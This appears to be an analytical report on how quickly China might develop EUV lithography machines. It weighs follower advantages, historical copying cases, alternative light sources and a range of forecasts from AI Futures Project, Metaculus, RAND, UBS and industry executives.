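The Shenzhen team had EUV light passing through a set of optics in early 2025, about six years after the export ban led China to step up its efforts. The first builders needed 20 years to get from Kinoshita's first images to ASML's first research machines. The comparison overstates China's speed, because its prototype is crude and contains foreign parts, but the Shenzhen engineers did save time by knowing what to build. A follower can skip most of the years ASML spent finding that out, but has to repeat many of the years it spent learning to build the machine well.

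### What a follower gains

A second builder's biggest advantage may be knowing that EUV works. IBM, NTT, Canon and Nikon all spent years on rival methods that failed. Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* points out that China already knows EUV works on a commercial scale. A government that knows this can fund the work without interruption, which the American laboratories' backers did not do. This mainly speeds up the first three milestones (EUV light, first image and research machine), because the worst funding gaps came before 2001.

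Papers and patents help with the same three milestones, especially the first two. Engineers developed EUV largely in public. VerWey traced its history through journal articles, conference talks and patents, starting from a technical handbook that leading EUV researchers published in 2008 and revised in 2018. The Livermore group published the thickness of each film in its mirrors, and Cymer's engineers published the speed of their droplets and the power of their lasers. Langdao built a working light source in two years, which suggests how much such material, and suppliers who have studied it, can help a new team. Companies are less open about the procedures behind their results. Espionage could fill some of these gaps. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times.

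A second builder that knows the dead ends can reach a pre-production machine sooner. The usual example is xenon, which ASML pursued before it turned to tin. Later discoveries would help a follower more, because Cymer had chosen tin by 2006 and its source still needed 11 more years. A team that knows from the start to spread each droplet with a pre-pulse, isolate the seed laser from the amplifiers and sweep out the tin with fresh hydrogen could save several of those years.

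Recruits can supply much of the knowledge that publications leave out. In a 2021 survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seven industry experts named talent with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They rated it about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined. SMIC's chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. AI Futures Project credits him and those engineers with making SMIC a global player.

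Former ASML engineers can help a second builder reach a research machine and a pre-production machine sooner, because they know how the parts have to work together and which faults to expect. Some may also know the light source, because ASML has owned its maker, Cymer, since 2013. But Zeiss polished the mirrors and Trumpf built the laser amplifiers, so that know-how is outside ASML. This may be why optics held the Shenzhen prototype back more than anything else.

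Old machines are useful mainly for the third milestone. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and engineers who take some apart can study most of a scanner except the EUV optics and source. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), a study of how states copy weapons, notes that engineers also can't work out software's logic by examining the hardware, because software doesn't follow observable physical laws as a wing does.

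Strong customer demand shortens the time to the last two milestones, which are chips on sale and volume output. ASML's suppliers waited years for large orders. AI Futures Project thinks demand for AI chips could lead Chinese firms to want more than 100 machines a year. Suppliers who expect such orders and have state funding can build factories earlier than ASML's did, but they still need a finished design before they can equip them.

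### What only practice can teach

Even the original maker can forget how to make something. The United States tried in the 1990s and again in 2005 to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s. Few records of the process remained, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that success took ten years and cost more than $90 million. The country had lost tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and that documents do not convey.

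Mirror making depends heavily on knowledge gained through practice. The required accuracy is public, but polishers have to learn how their own tools remove material from a particular piece of glass. The equipment is also expensive. Laser Focus World puts Zeiss's investment in High-NA production, including the chambers for testing the optics, at €700 million.

Even good information about a part may not be enough to make it. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made their quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan, in breach of export controls. A second EUV builder would find it harder to buy the equipment it lacked, because Zeiss and ASML developed their most advanced measuring tools for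 their own use.

The light source takes time for a different reason. Engineers have to run it to find out how long it lasts. Testing ten successive collector designs for 35 days each, as long as ASML's lasted in 2018, would take almost a year, not counting the time to analyse each failure and build the next version. Early versions fail quickly, so engineers learn from them sooner, but tests take longer as the source improves.

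Putting the parts together creates problems that none of them has alone. The wafer stage accelerates at up to three times the force of gravity and has to hold the wafer in place to within a nanometre. Meanwhile, according to Laser Focus World, the light heats the wafer with 30 kilowatts per square metre. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, so if a field 26 mm wide warms by a tenth of a degree, it grows by:

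26 mm × 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 7 nm

That is about half the width of the finest lines. Engineers can design the clamp, the cooling and the sensors separately, but they find out how well the parts work together only by running the machine. A brighter source or a faster stage changes the heating and forces them to adjust everything again.

The last part of the learning has to happen in a working chip factory. When a wafer comes out wrong, the cause may be the scanner, the mask, the resist or a later step such as etching, and the toolmaker and the chipmaker have to find it together. TSMC's head of EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have less experience to offer. SMIC had revenue of $8 billion in 2024, while TSMC had $122 billion in 2025. AI Futures Project suggests that SMIC's engineers may be worse at tracing a fault to the right machine, and that poor yields at SMIC's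 most advanced node would leave fewer good wafers for tests.

Chinese factories have also avoided Chinese scanners. In 2023 a semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". This has begun to change for DUV scanners. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) reports that chipmakers are testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on simpler chips while engineers refine it.

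How quickly a factory can learn depends on how many wafers its scanners expose. ASML's customers had exposed roughly two million on EUV machines by the start of 2018, the year before the first chips went on sale. Five Chinese scanners that each managed 500 a day would need:

2,000,000 / (5 × 500) = 800 days

At 100 wafers a day, a plausible rate for a 10-watt source that breaks down often, exposing the same number would take 11 years. A follower that knows what to look for may need far fewer wafers. Even so, a weak source delays work on masks and resists as well as the scanner, because chipmakers need exposed wafers to improve them.

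### Suppliers tied to ASML

ASML's most important suppliers will not help a rival. According to AI Futures Project, ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, works exclusively with ASML. Zeiss supplied its first lithography optics in 1983 to Philips, which spun off ASML a year later. ASML does not own Trumpf, the only supplier of the drive laser, but the two have a similarly close partnership.

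Export controls would keep Zeiss and Trumpf from supplying China even without these ties. The ties would matter more to a builder in Japan or the United States, which could otherwise have bought the mirrors and the laser and concentrated on the rest. Such a builder would have to make its own optics, as Nikon did, or find another supplier and wait for it to learn how to make them.

China's weaknesses also extend well beyond the scanner. VerWey lists some 30 known suppliers of EUV components, masks, resists and related equipment, and none is based in mainland China. The blank masks come from two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, and most of the resist makers are Japanese or American. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resists, according to AI Futures Project, and they sell very little resist even for DUV. Chipmakers cannot stockpile resist for a decade, because it degrades in storage.

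Foreign controls cover advanced machines for deposition, etching and measurement, and without these machines a Chinese factory may be unable to tell whether an EUV scanner is good enough for the 5 nm node. But the controls have pushed Chinese chipmakers towards domestic etching, deposition and cleaning tools, whose makers have had very strong sales. A laboratory can build a research machine with imported chemicals and a few foreign instruments, but independent EUV capability requires replacements for all of them.

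### How fast states have copied before

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying has become harder as technology has become more complex. A copier needs access to foreign knowledge and the laboratories, factories and skilled people to use it. Before the First World War both were fairly easy to get. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp could apply what it already knew to armour and guns. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 by the 2010s, when thousands of engineers each knew a small part of the design. An EUV scanner has 100,000 parts, which puts it closer to a modern combat aircraft than to one from the 1930s.

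Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China still needed about 20 years to put its J-20 into service, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken, and in 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22.

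Engines caused much of the trouble. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. At one point the engines in its version of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original. A more advanced engine exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause of its problems. By 2021, however, China was displaying J-20 fighters with Chinese engines, more than 30 years after work on that engine family began.

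The Soviet atomic bomb is the strongest case on the other side. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Gilli and Gilli count Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could still copy easily, but the bomb was one of the most complex projects of its time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American programme, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the design. They spent most of the next four years finding uranium and building the reactor and chemical plant that produced the plutonium. The state could speed up this work with money and forced labour.

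Repeating the early EUV milestones looks much like repeating the atomic bomb, because the design is known, insiders have shared what they know, and one working machine counts as a success whatever it costs. The resemblance is weaker for a machine that has to run in a factory, because a bomb has to work only once, while an EUV source that fires 50,000 times a second has to hit more than a trillion droplets a year.

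From the pre-production machine onwards, jet engines are the better comparison. A turbine blade, like a collector mirror, has to survive months of heat and damage. Its quality depends on how the maker formed and coated it, which engineers can't fully work out from a finished sample. They learn how long either part lasts by running it until it fails. Langdao's source falls short of ASML's in running time, much as the Chinese engines reached 30 flying hours compared with 400 for the original.

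Still, EUV differs from a fighter engine in ways that favour the copier. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) notes that a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter, whereas ASML's newest scanners were down 20 to 30% of the time in late 2018, just before volume production. An inferior fighter may also lose to a better one, but a scanner half as fast as ASML's still prints chips, and a government can pay for two. The precision EUV requires, however, favours the original maker. Gilli and Gilli cite an error of a tenth of a millimetre as serious in an engine, and the error allowed on an EUV mirror is about 500,000 times smaller.

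The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) reasonably argues that if complexity were enough to prevent copying, governments would not need export controls or non-proliferation treaties. Some of China's delay with weapons may therefore be due to restrictions on what it could buy. For EUV, complexity and export controls reinforce each other, because the controls apply to many of the parts and tools that are hardest to make.

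### Other ways to make the light

The tin source took ASML so long to develop that a second builder might hope to avoid it. Discharge plasma is the oldest alternative. An electric current passes through tin vapour, and its magnetic field squeezes the vapour until it is hot and dense enough to emit EUV light. In the version that Chinese groups have pursued, a small laser first vaporises the tin.

*China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* (Hutcheson, 2025) describes the Chinese source as a version of 15-year-old Western technology and 20 times less powerful. Discharge sources like this one are compact and efficient enough for inspecting masks or testing materials. The Japanese company Ushio supplies the EUV source at EBL2, a test facility in Delft, under a multi-year agreement (TNO, 2026), the latest in a partnership of more than a decade. China could also use discharge sources in research machines,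 as ASML did. For volume production, it would face the electrode wear that led ASML to give up the method, and it would still need the rest of the scanner.

Two other routes use particle accelerators. Fast electrons emit light when magnets bend their path, but in an ordinary storage ring they do so independently, and the light at any one wavelength is weak. If electrons travel in bunches much shorter than the wavelength, their waves add up in step:

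- N electrons emitting independently: power proportional to N
- N electrons emitting in step: power proportional to N²

Tsinghua University in Beijing is pursuing steady-state microbunching, which uses a laser to form such bunches and aims to preserve them as the electrons circle the ring, so that they emit strongly on every lap. Researchers from Tsinghua and Germany demonstrated the basic mechanism in Berlin in 2021 with a laser wavelength of 1,064 nm, about 80 times that of EUV light. The Tsinghua group has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing, but it has not yet shown a source that could supply a factory.

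A free-electron laser sends electrons through a long row of alternating magnets. The electrons wiggle and emit light, and the light pushes them into bunches, which then emit far more. xLight, an American start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to place one laser beside a chip factory and send its light to many scanners. Kelez's *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL* shows a single source feeding six standard and four High-NA scanners, with a third-generation target of 3,000 watts. The company's roadmap to 2030 includes first light and a first wafer.

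xLight was in talks to raise $350 million in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, and by August it was seeking a deal with ASML (Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*). It needs one, because it plans to supply ASML's scanners rather than replace them. ASML seems content with tin. In September it turned down an accelerator source that Elon Musk backs and stayed with its plan for 1,000-watt plasma sources, as Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*.

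An accelerator would remove the tin, and with it the droplet generator and the dirty collector. Its power could also make up for dim mirrors. If each of a scanner's eleven reflections returned 60% of the light instead of 70%, the source would have to be stronger by a factor of:

(0.70 / 0.60)¹¹ ≈ 5.5

A builder with poor mirror coatings could use a 1,400-watt accelerator source to expose wafers about as fast as a 250-watt tin source does with good mirrors, provided that the mirrors withstood the extra heat. But more power would not correct the blur caused by a mirror with the wrong shape. The builder would still need accurate optics, stages, masks and resists. A fault in the shared source would also stop every scanner connected to it.

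The American start-up Substrate is trying to build a complete lithography machine that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator. These have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, so they could in principle print finer lines. However, an EUV scanner's mirrors would not reflect them well, and X-ray proximity lithography, which needs no mirrors to form an image, failed because of its masks. AI Futures Project considers Substrate more speculative than xLight. Substrate's engineers could reuse less of ASML's published work than a builder of ordinary EUV scanners could, and they would have to discover for themselves which approaches fail.

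## Forecasts based on ASML's history

Most forecasts of when China will have EUV start from how long ASML took. The most detailed is the June 2026 post by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and The Substrate, a publication unconnected with the X-ray start-up Substrate. The post concludes that forecasters should start from the late 2030s for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV, then adjust for China's circumstances.

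To meet the milestone in this forecast, Chinese EUV machines must be in large-scale commercial use, making chips at the 5 nm node or better, so a prototype that prints a few working chips does not count. This is at least the fifth of the six milestones (chips on sale) and close to the sixth (volume output).

### Two ways of counting

The first method measures how long the whole industry took. EUV LLC began work in 1997, and TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV 23 years later, in 2020. The post gives two possible starting dates for China: 2015, when the government's "Made in China 2025" plan made EUV a goal, and 2021, when Huawei began backing Chinese toolmakers after losing access to TSMC.

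- 2015 + 23 = 2038
- 2021 + 23 = 2044

The second method compares the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 with ASML's earlier machines. The post treats the prototype as roughly equal to the research machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. It rejects ASML's pre-production machine of 2010 as a match because the prototype relies on foreign parts.

- Equal to a 2008 machine: 2025 + 12 = 2037
- Equal to a 2006 machine: 2025 + 14 = 2039

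The post then takes the midpoint of each range as its median, which gives 2041 for the industry method and 2038 for the product method.

The two estimates are not independent, because both depend on how good the prototype is. If China started in 2015 and kept the original pace, by 2025 it would have reached the stage of 2007, when ASML's research machines were in use. If it started in 2021, it would only have reached the stage of 2001, when the American laboratories finished their test stand. Matching the prototype with that test stand gives 2025 + 19 = 2044, the same as the later industry date.

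Knowing what the prototype can print would therefore narrow the range considerably. Reuters' sources didn't describe any printed pattern, so the match with 2006 may overstate the prototype's progress.

A more optimistic forecast assumes that China started in 2021 and that its prototype equals ASML's machines of 2006. China would then have done in four years what took the first builders nine. At that rate, the 13 years from ASML's research machines to chips on sale would shrink to about six, and China would be selling chips made with its own EUV machines in 2031. But papers, recruits and salvaged parts save the most time at the beginning, so the later stages are unlikely to shrink as much.

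According to the post, published research, espionage, recruitment, foreign parts, state money, strong demand for AI chips and help from AI itself could bring the dates forward. Inexperienced suppliers, reluctant chipmakers and export controls on other tools could push them back. The post does not estimate how many years each factor would add or subtract, and it gives no final date or probability. Its late-2030s estimate is a base rate that does not account for these factors.

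AI Futures Project doesn't sell chip equipment. But its post treats lithography as central to American competition with China over AI, and late dates for China building EUV machines make export controls look more effective.

### How far other assumptions move the dates

The post's end date is the start of TSMC's 5 nm production. Phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale a year earlier, in 2019, and using that date instead takes one year off every result.

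Removing ASML's avoidable delays makes a bigger difference. By the earlier estimate, a determined funder could have saved up to three of the five years of weak demand between 2001 and 2006. This shortens the industry method's forecast but not the product method's, which counts from 2006. Only faster work on the light source and supply chain can shorten the product method's forecast.

The same estimates of what a determined funder would have needed give:

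- From 1997: 12 to 18 years instead of 22
- From 2006: 6 to 10 years instead of 13

| Assumptions | Industry method | Product method |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |
| End in 2019 | 2037 to 2043 | 2036 to 2038 |
| End in 2019, without three years of weak demand | 2034 to 2040 | 2036 to 2038 |
| End in 2019, only the years a determined funder needed | 2027 to 2039 | 2031 to 2035 |
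| End in 2019, prototype equal to the 2001 test stand | 2037 to 2043 | 2043 |

The 2027 date is not credible, since the prototype had made no working chips by December 2025. It assumes the fastest pace and a start in 2015, when China had a target for EUV but had not yet begun its crash effort. Counting from 2019, when the sales ban took effect, gives 2031 to 2037.

Choosing 2019 or 2020 therefore hardly matters, but judgments about ASML's delays can change the forecast by five years or more. Those judgments assume a funder with access to ASML's suppliers. China is determined, but it still has to develop its own equivalents of Zeiss and Trumpf.

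### Problems with the method

ASML is the only company that has brought EUV into production, so its record cannot show how much the time varies from one builder to another. A forecast based only on ASML is also too early, because it leaves out the companies that failed. Canon and Nikon tried to build the same machine and gave up, so a base rate drawn from all three companies would include two failures. State funding would remove the commercial reason for quitting, but the technical risk would remain.

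A forecast based on ASML's pace may be too late, because a follower already knows which approaches work. But China's J-20 fighter took about as long to develop as the American F-22, and the Soviet atomic bomb took about a year longer than the Manhattan Project's. Both followers had a known design to aim for but weaker industries.

The forecast depends heavily on whether China can develop the parts at the same time, which AI Futures Project lists as an open question. TrendForce (2025) estimated that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum environment each took about ten years to come close to volume production. If China started all four in 2025 and matched that pace, it would reach the same stage in about 2035. This assumes that no team has to wait for another, but a weak light source forces the other teams to wait.

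**Midpoints used as medians.** A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls in the middle of a range only if early and late outcomes balance, and development projects can run late by far more than they can finish early. Suppose China could take anywhere from half to twice ASML's 13 years, with every ratio in between equally likely on a logarithmic scale:

- Range: 6.5 to 26 years, or about 2031 to 2051
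- Midpoint: 16 years, or 2041
- Median: 13 years, or 2038

In this example the midpoint is three years too late. But the chance that China never succeeds makes the median later. If that chance were one in five, the median would be about 2040, because half of all outcomes is 62.5% of the successful ones (0.5 / 0.8).

A bigger fault is that the ranges are too narrow. The product method's range of 2037 to 2039 reflects only uncertainty about which ASML machine to choose. In 2003 the chip industry expected EUV in six years, but it took 16. A forecast for a secret programme in another country should allow for errors at least as large.

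### The immersion DUV forecast and the machines of July 2026

The post applies the same two methods to immersion DUV. Here the milestone is large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines. TSMC reached the equivalent milestone with ASML's machines in 2018.

| Chinese starting point | Interval added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 years, from Nikon's first DUV research tool (1988) to 2018 | 2032 |
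| SMEE's first 248 nm tool, 2011 | 27 years, from ASML's first such tool (1991) to 2018 | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its first one capable of 7 nm (2015) | 2033 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to 2018 | 2036 |

The first row compares the founding of a company with the delivery of a finished tool. ASML was founded in 1984, so comparing the two companies' foundings means adding 34 years, which gives 2036 instead of 2032.

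A month after the post, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion machines. This was somewhat earlier than Yuliangsheng's 2027 target for mass production. But the forecast is about making 7 nm chips in commercial volume, so the news does not count against it. The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for tests, according to James, and nobody has published their speed or how accurately they align one layer with another. Delays at Japanese parts suppliers have limited output to about five machines in 2026.

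The news could still justify a small change. The post assumed that China would have a rough equivalent of ASML's NXT:1950i, a machine from 2009, by 2027. The *Financial Times* had already compared Yuliangsheng's scanner with that model in September 2025, though the comparison didn't cover reliability. If the machines perform alike, China is two years ahead of the post's assumption, and the product method gives 2031 to 2034 instead of 2033 to 2036.

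A new purchasing rule may help more. James reports that since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. That weakens one of the post's main arguments for a later date, which is that chipmakers are reluctant to use Chinese scanners. However, chipmakers may be able to meet much of the quota with other tools. In 2025, Chinese suppliers already accounted for over 40% of purchases in etching and thin-film deposition, compared with 18% in lithography, where the purchases were mostly for older chips and packaging.

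The Swiss bank UBS seems more optimistic about immersion DUV than AI Futures Project. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS analysts expect high-volume production of immersion machines between about 2028 and 2031. Both forecasts could be right, because building many machines is an earlier milestone than making 7 nm chips on them. TSMC's 7 nm production came nine years after ASML's NXT:1950i.

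China has a mixed record of meeting its official dates. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025. Production reportedly started at least a year and a half after that deadline. The roadmap also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, but AI Futures Project found that SMEE had sold almost none.

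AI Futures Project advises readers to ignore announcements about single machines and watch how many Chinese scanners enter factories. It also recommends following the details of China's five-year plan to 2030. Chinese academics and industry executives have proposed stable 14 nm production and a trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm line. Commercial 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s, near the start of the post's forecast range. For EUV, James suggests watching for a first wafer from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. A published image from that wafer would also help settle which ASML machine the prototype resembles.

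### What survey experts and forecasting crowds answered

In 2021, CSET asked seven experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The answer depends on what counts as competitive. A country could sell good DUV machines without having EUV, or run its own EUV machines at a cost no foreign customer would accept. The survey therefore does not give a date for any of the six milestones.

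Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have been answering the question *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). By August 2025, 27 people had answered. Their median was November 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between September 2025 and October 2030. By November 2025, the median had moved to June 2027. AI Futures Project notes that the question requires a "fully functional" machine, which could mean a single prototype. On that reading, a median of 2027 is compatible with volume production in the late 2030s.

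Other Metaculus questions concern later milestones. *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) drew 38 forecasters, who put the chance at 80%. A firm could offer a machine for sale before anyone had shown that it worked well in a factory. On a related question, forecasters gave a 90% chance that a Chinese chip factory would have a volume process that uses EUV before 2033. That question's title does not require the machine to be Chinese, so an end to the export ban could also lead to a yes.

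*Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), a question from the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American policy research organisation, set a clearer test. A Chinese organisation had to produce machines before 2030 that expose at least 90 wafers an hour, and research machines, prototypes and demonstrations were excluded. Forecasters collectively put the chance at 45% when the question closed at the end of November 2024.

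The throughput formula shows what this would take. At 90 wafers an hour, each wafer gets 40 seconds, of which handling uses 10.5. With ASML's optics and a dose of 20 millijoules:

- Power at the wafer: 16.5 J / 29.5 s ≈ 0.56 W
- Source power: 0.56 W / 0.0044 ≈ 127 W

ASML's customers had 125-watt EUV light sources in 2016, ten years after ASML's first research machines. China would have to reach that power within five years of its prototype and make the scanner reliable enough for a factory. The question allowed foreign parts, so meeting its terms would be easier than achieving independent EUV capability, but a 45% probability still looks high.

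The same initiative asked about immersion DUV in *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024). With 13 months left, the crowd gave a 37% chance that China would produce machines capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026. When the deadline came, SMIC was still testing a prototype. Events with a 37% chance often fail to happen, so one miss is weak evidence that the crowd was too optimistic, but the prototype's successors were still in factory trials in late 2026.

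RAND wanted the answers to inform proposals for American policy. Ying Yi Dang, the fellow who helped write the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that she would compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's own analysts. The forecasters received no scores, so they had less reason to be careful.

In May 2026, RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates and revise them after hearing the group's reasoning. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the study, which has the same title, the two groups named similar factors and the panel was slightly more accurate. Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so this is weak evidence of which method is better for EUV. The EUV question closed a year before Reuters described the Shenzhen prototype, so the crowd's 45% does not reflect that news.

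### What people in the industry have said

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has repeatedly said China is "10 to 15 years" behind. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that in December 2024 he told the Dutch newspaper *NRC* that banning EUV exports would leave China that far behind the West. He was comparing Chinese chipmakers with Intel, TSMC and Samsung, and describing a lag in chip technology caused by the lack of EUV machines, not the time China would need to build one.

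Fouquet gave the same figure in November 2026, again about China's advanced chip technology. The headline of the report, 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026), nevertheless asks how far China is from an EUV machine. The unchanged figure fits a lag behind the leaders, which can stay the same for years because they keep advancing. An estimate of the time left until China catches up should have shrunk over those two years. Fortune (2024) reported that Fouquet also doubted in 2024 that China could easily recreate EUV machines, but the "10 to 15 years" does not measure that difficulty.

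In September 2026 an interviewer asked Frank Rohmund, who heads Zeiss's semiconductor business, about an estimate that China would need 15 years to develop its own EUV scanner. Rohmund called the estimate reasonable (Kwon (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*), which would put a Chinese scanner at about 2041. He also said it was hard to judge how fast China was progressing.

Both men know the technology well but have a stake in the answer. ASML and Zeiss profit from DUV sales to China and have warned that tighter restrictions would encourage Chinese development. Saying that China is far behind in EUV supports their argument that existing controls are enough and reassures shareholders that the monopoly is safe.

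UBS expects China to have no viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade, so not before about 2036. This is a lower limit, which may be enough for the bank's investor clients, who mainly want to know how long ASML's profits will last. The Next Web's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, is a much weaker claim, since "this decade" ends in 2030. UBS also compares China's present capabilities with ASML's around 2004, 15 years before EUV entered volume production. At ASML's pace, China would reach volume production in about 2041.

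The Korean specialists are similarly cautious. Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade* reported that Ahn Jin-ho said earlier in 2026 that a one-off demonstration of a Chinese EUV system was possible, but a high-volume machine within ten years was unlikely. In October Jo wrote that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within a decade, and quoted Ahn and Kim Hyung-joon. Since Ahn appears in both articles, they are not fully independent evidence. Both professors work in South Korea, whose largest chipmakers compete with China's and depend on ASML's scanners.

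Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, was more optimistic in a podcast interview in March 2026. Asked whether China would have fully domestic EUV by 2030, he said he expected "working tools" but not the ability to make many. AI Futures Project describes this as a forecast of "pre-commercial" machines, a label that would fit any EUV machine ASML built between 2006 and 2019. Patel also said that ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. If China had working machines in 2030 and then took as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037.

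Patel was sure that China would be self-sufficient in DUV by 2030. He thought it might build about 100 DUV machines a year, but called that figure "a shot in the dark". SemiAnalysis sells data on chip factories and their tools. It has no obvious reason to prefer an early or a late date for Chinese EUV, but Patel said its work focuses on much shorter periods.

### The forecasts by milestone

Commentators often compare forecasts of different things. Reuters' text, as reposted on SemiWiki, contrasts 2030, the more realistic date for working chips from the prototype, with the decade that analysts thought China needed to match the West on chips. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) treats the same 2030 as the earliest date for commercial viability. CNAS, a Washington think tank, was arguing that older DUV machines were the more urgent threat. Sorting the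 forecasts removes much of the apparent conflict:

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Research machine, possibly a single prototype | Metaculus | Median of June 2027 |
| Working chips from the prototype | Chinese government | Target of 2028 |
| Working chips from the prototype | People close to the project | 2030 |
| Pre-production machines | Patel | By 2030 |
| Machine fast enough for production | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 45% before 2030 |
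| Machine on the market | DerMannOhneEigenschaften | 80% before 2033 |
| Volume production of chips with EUV | Metaculus crowd | 90% before 2033 |
| Volume production of chips with EUV | Patel, by adding five to seven years | 2035 to 2037 |
| Viable or high-volume machine | UBS and Ahn | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Commercial 5 nm production | AI Futures Project | 2037 to 2044, before adjustments |
| China's own EUV machine, stage unclear | Rohmund | About 2041 |

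None of the forecasts gives a date for the sixth milestone, building dozens of scanners a year. For the early milestones, they differ by only about three years. A working prototype in 2028 or 2030 would be consistent with forecasts of commercial production around 2040, since ASML took 13 years to get from a prototype to commercial production.

Forecasts for production machines still differ. Metaculus forecasters thought a Chinese scanner would probably be on sale before 2033, while UBS and Ahn think a viable one is unlikely before 2036. The looser wording of the Metaculus questions explains some of this gap, but probably not all.

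The specialists seem more credible. The crowds were small, and they made these forecasts before Reuters reported how crude the prototype was. But "a decade" and "15 years" are round numbers, and none of the specialists has shown how they arrived at them. One of the crowd's forecasts can be checked in thirteen months. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that a chipmaker would use a Chinese immersion scanner in volume production before 2028, and the machines are still in trials.

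## How far money and AI could shorten the work

None of these forecasts quantifies how much AI could help. AI Futures Project expects physical experiments to hold back much of the work even with AI. It also thinks AI could speed up several parts, and calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty.

How much time AI and money could save depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking and how much is waiting for parts to be made and tested. An AI system might propose a better collector mirror in minutes, but engineers would still have to make it and run it until it failed. Money can pay for ten test rigs, but a month-long test still takes a month on each.

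### How long the physical work takes

A builder with a research machine still has to improve its mirrors, make its light source last, assemble better scanners, run wafers through a factory and equip suppliers to build in quantity. The table compares how long these steps took ASML and its partners with estimates of the shortest time each could take. The estimates assume ample money and engineers who lose no time deciding what to do next.

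| Step | Durations on record | Shortest plausible time (judgment) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Seven years for Zeiss's High-NA optics, from announcement to shipment | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Source lifetime tests | About a month each for a collector or droplet generator of 2017–18 | 1 to 2 years |
| Assembly and installation | Ten weeks to assemble a laser, four months to install the first High-NA scanner | 0.5 to 1 year |
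| Wafer cycles | Up to six months from bare wafer to finished chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Plants and suppliers | Three years for ASML to go from three or four EUV scanners a year to 26 | 1 to 3 years |

The figure for mirrors applies if the builder only has to correct an existing design. Zeiss took much longer on High-NA because it had to develop new optics and a new machine to measure them.

Engineers can test the source while the polishers work. Testing ten collector designs one after another, at about a month each, would take nearly a year. ASML's present collectors last well over a year, so proving that a new design lasts as long would take just as much time. A follower could start production with collectors that last a month and accept the downtime. Engineers can also age a collector faster by running the source harder, but the extra heat may cause failures that would not occur in normal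 use.

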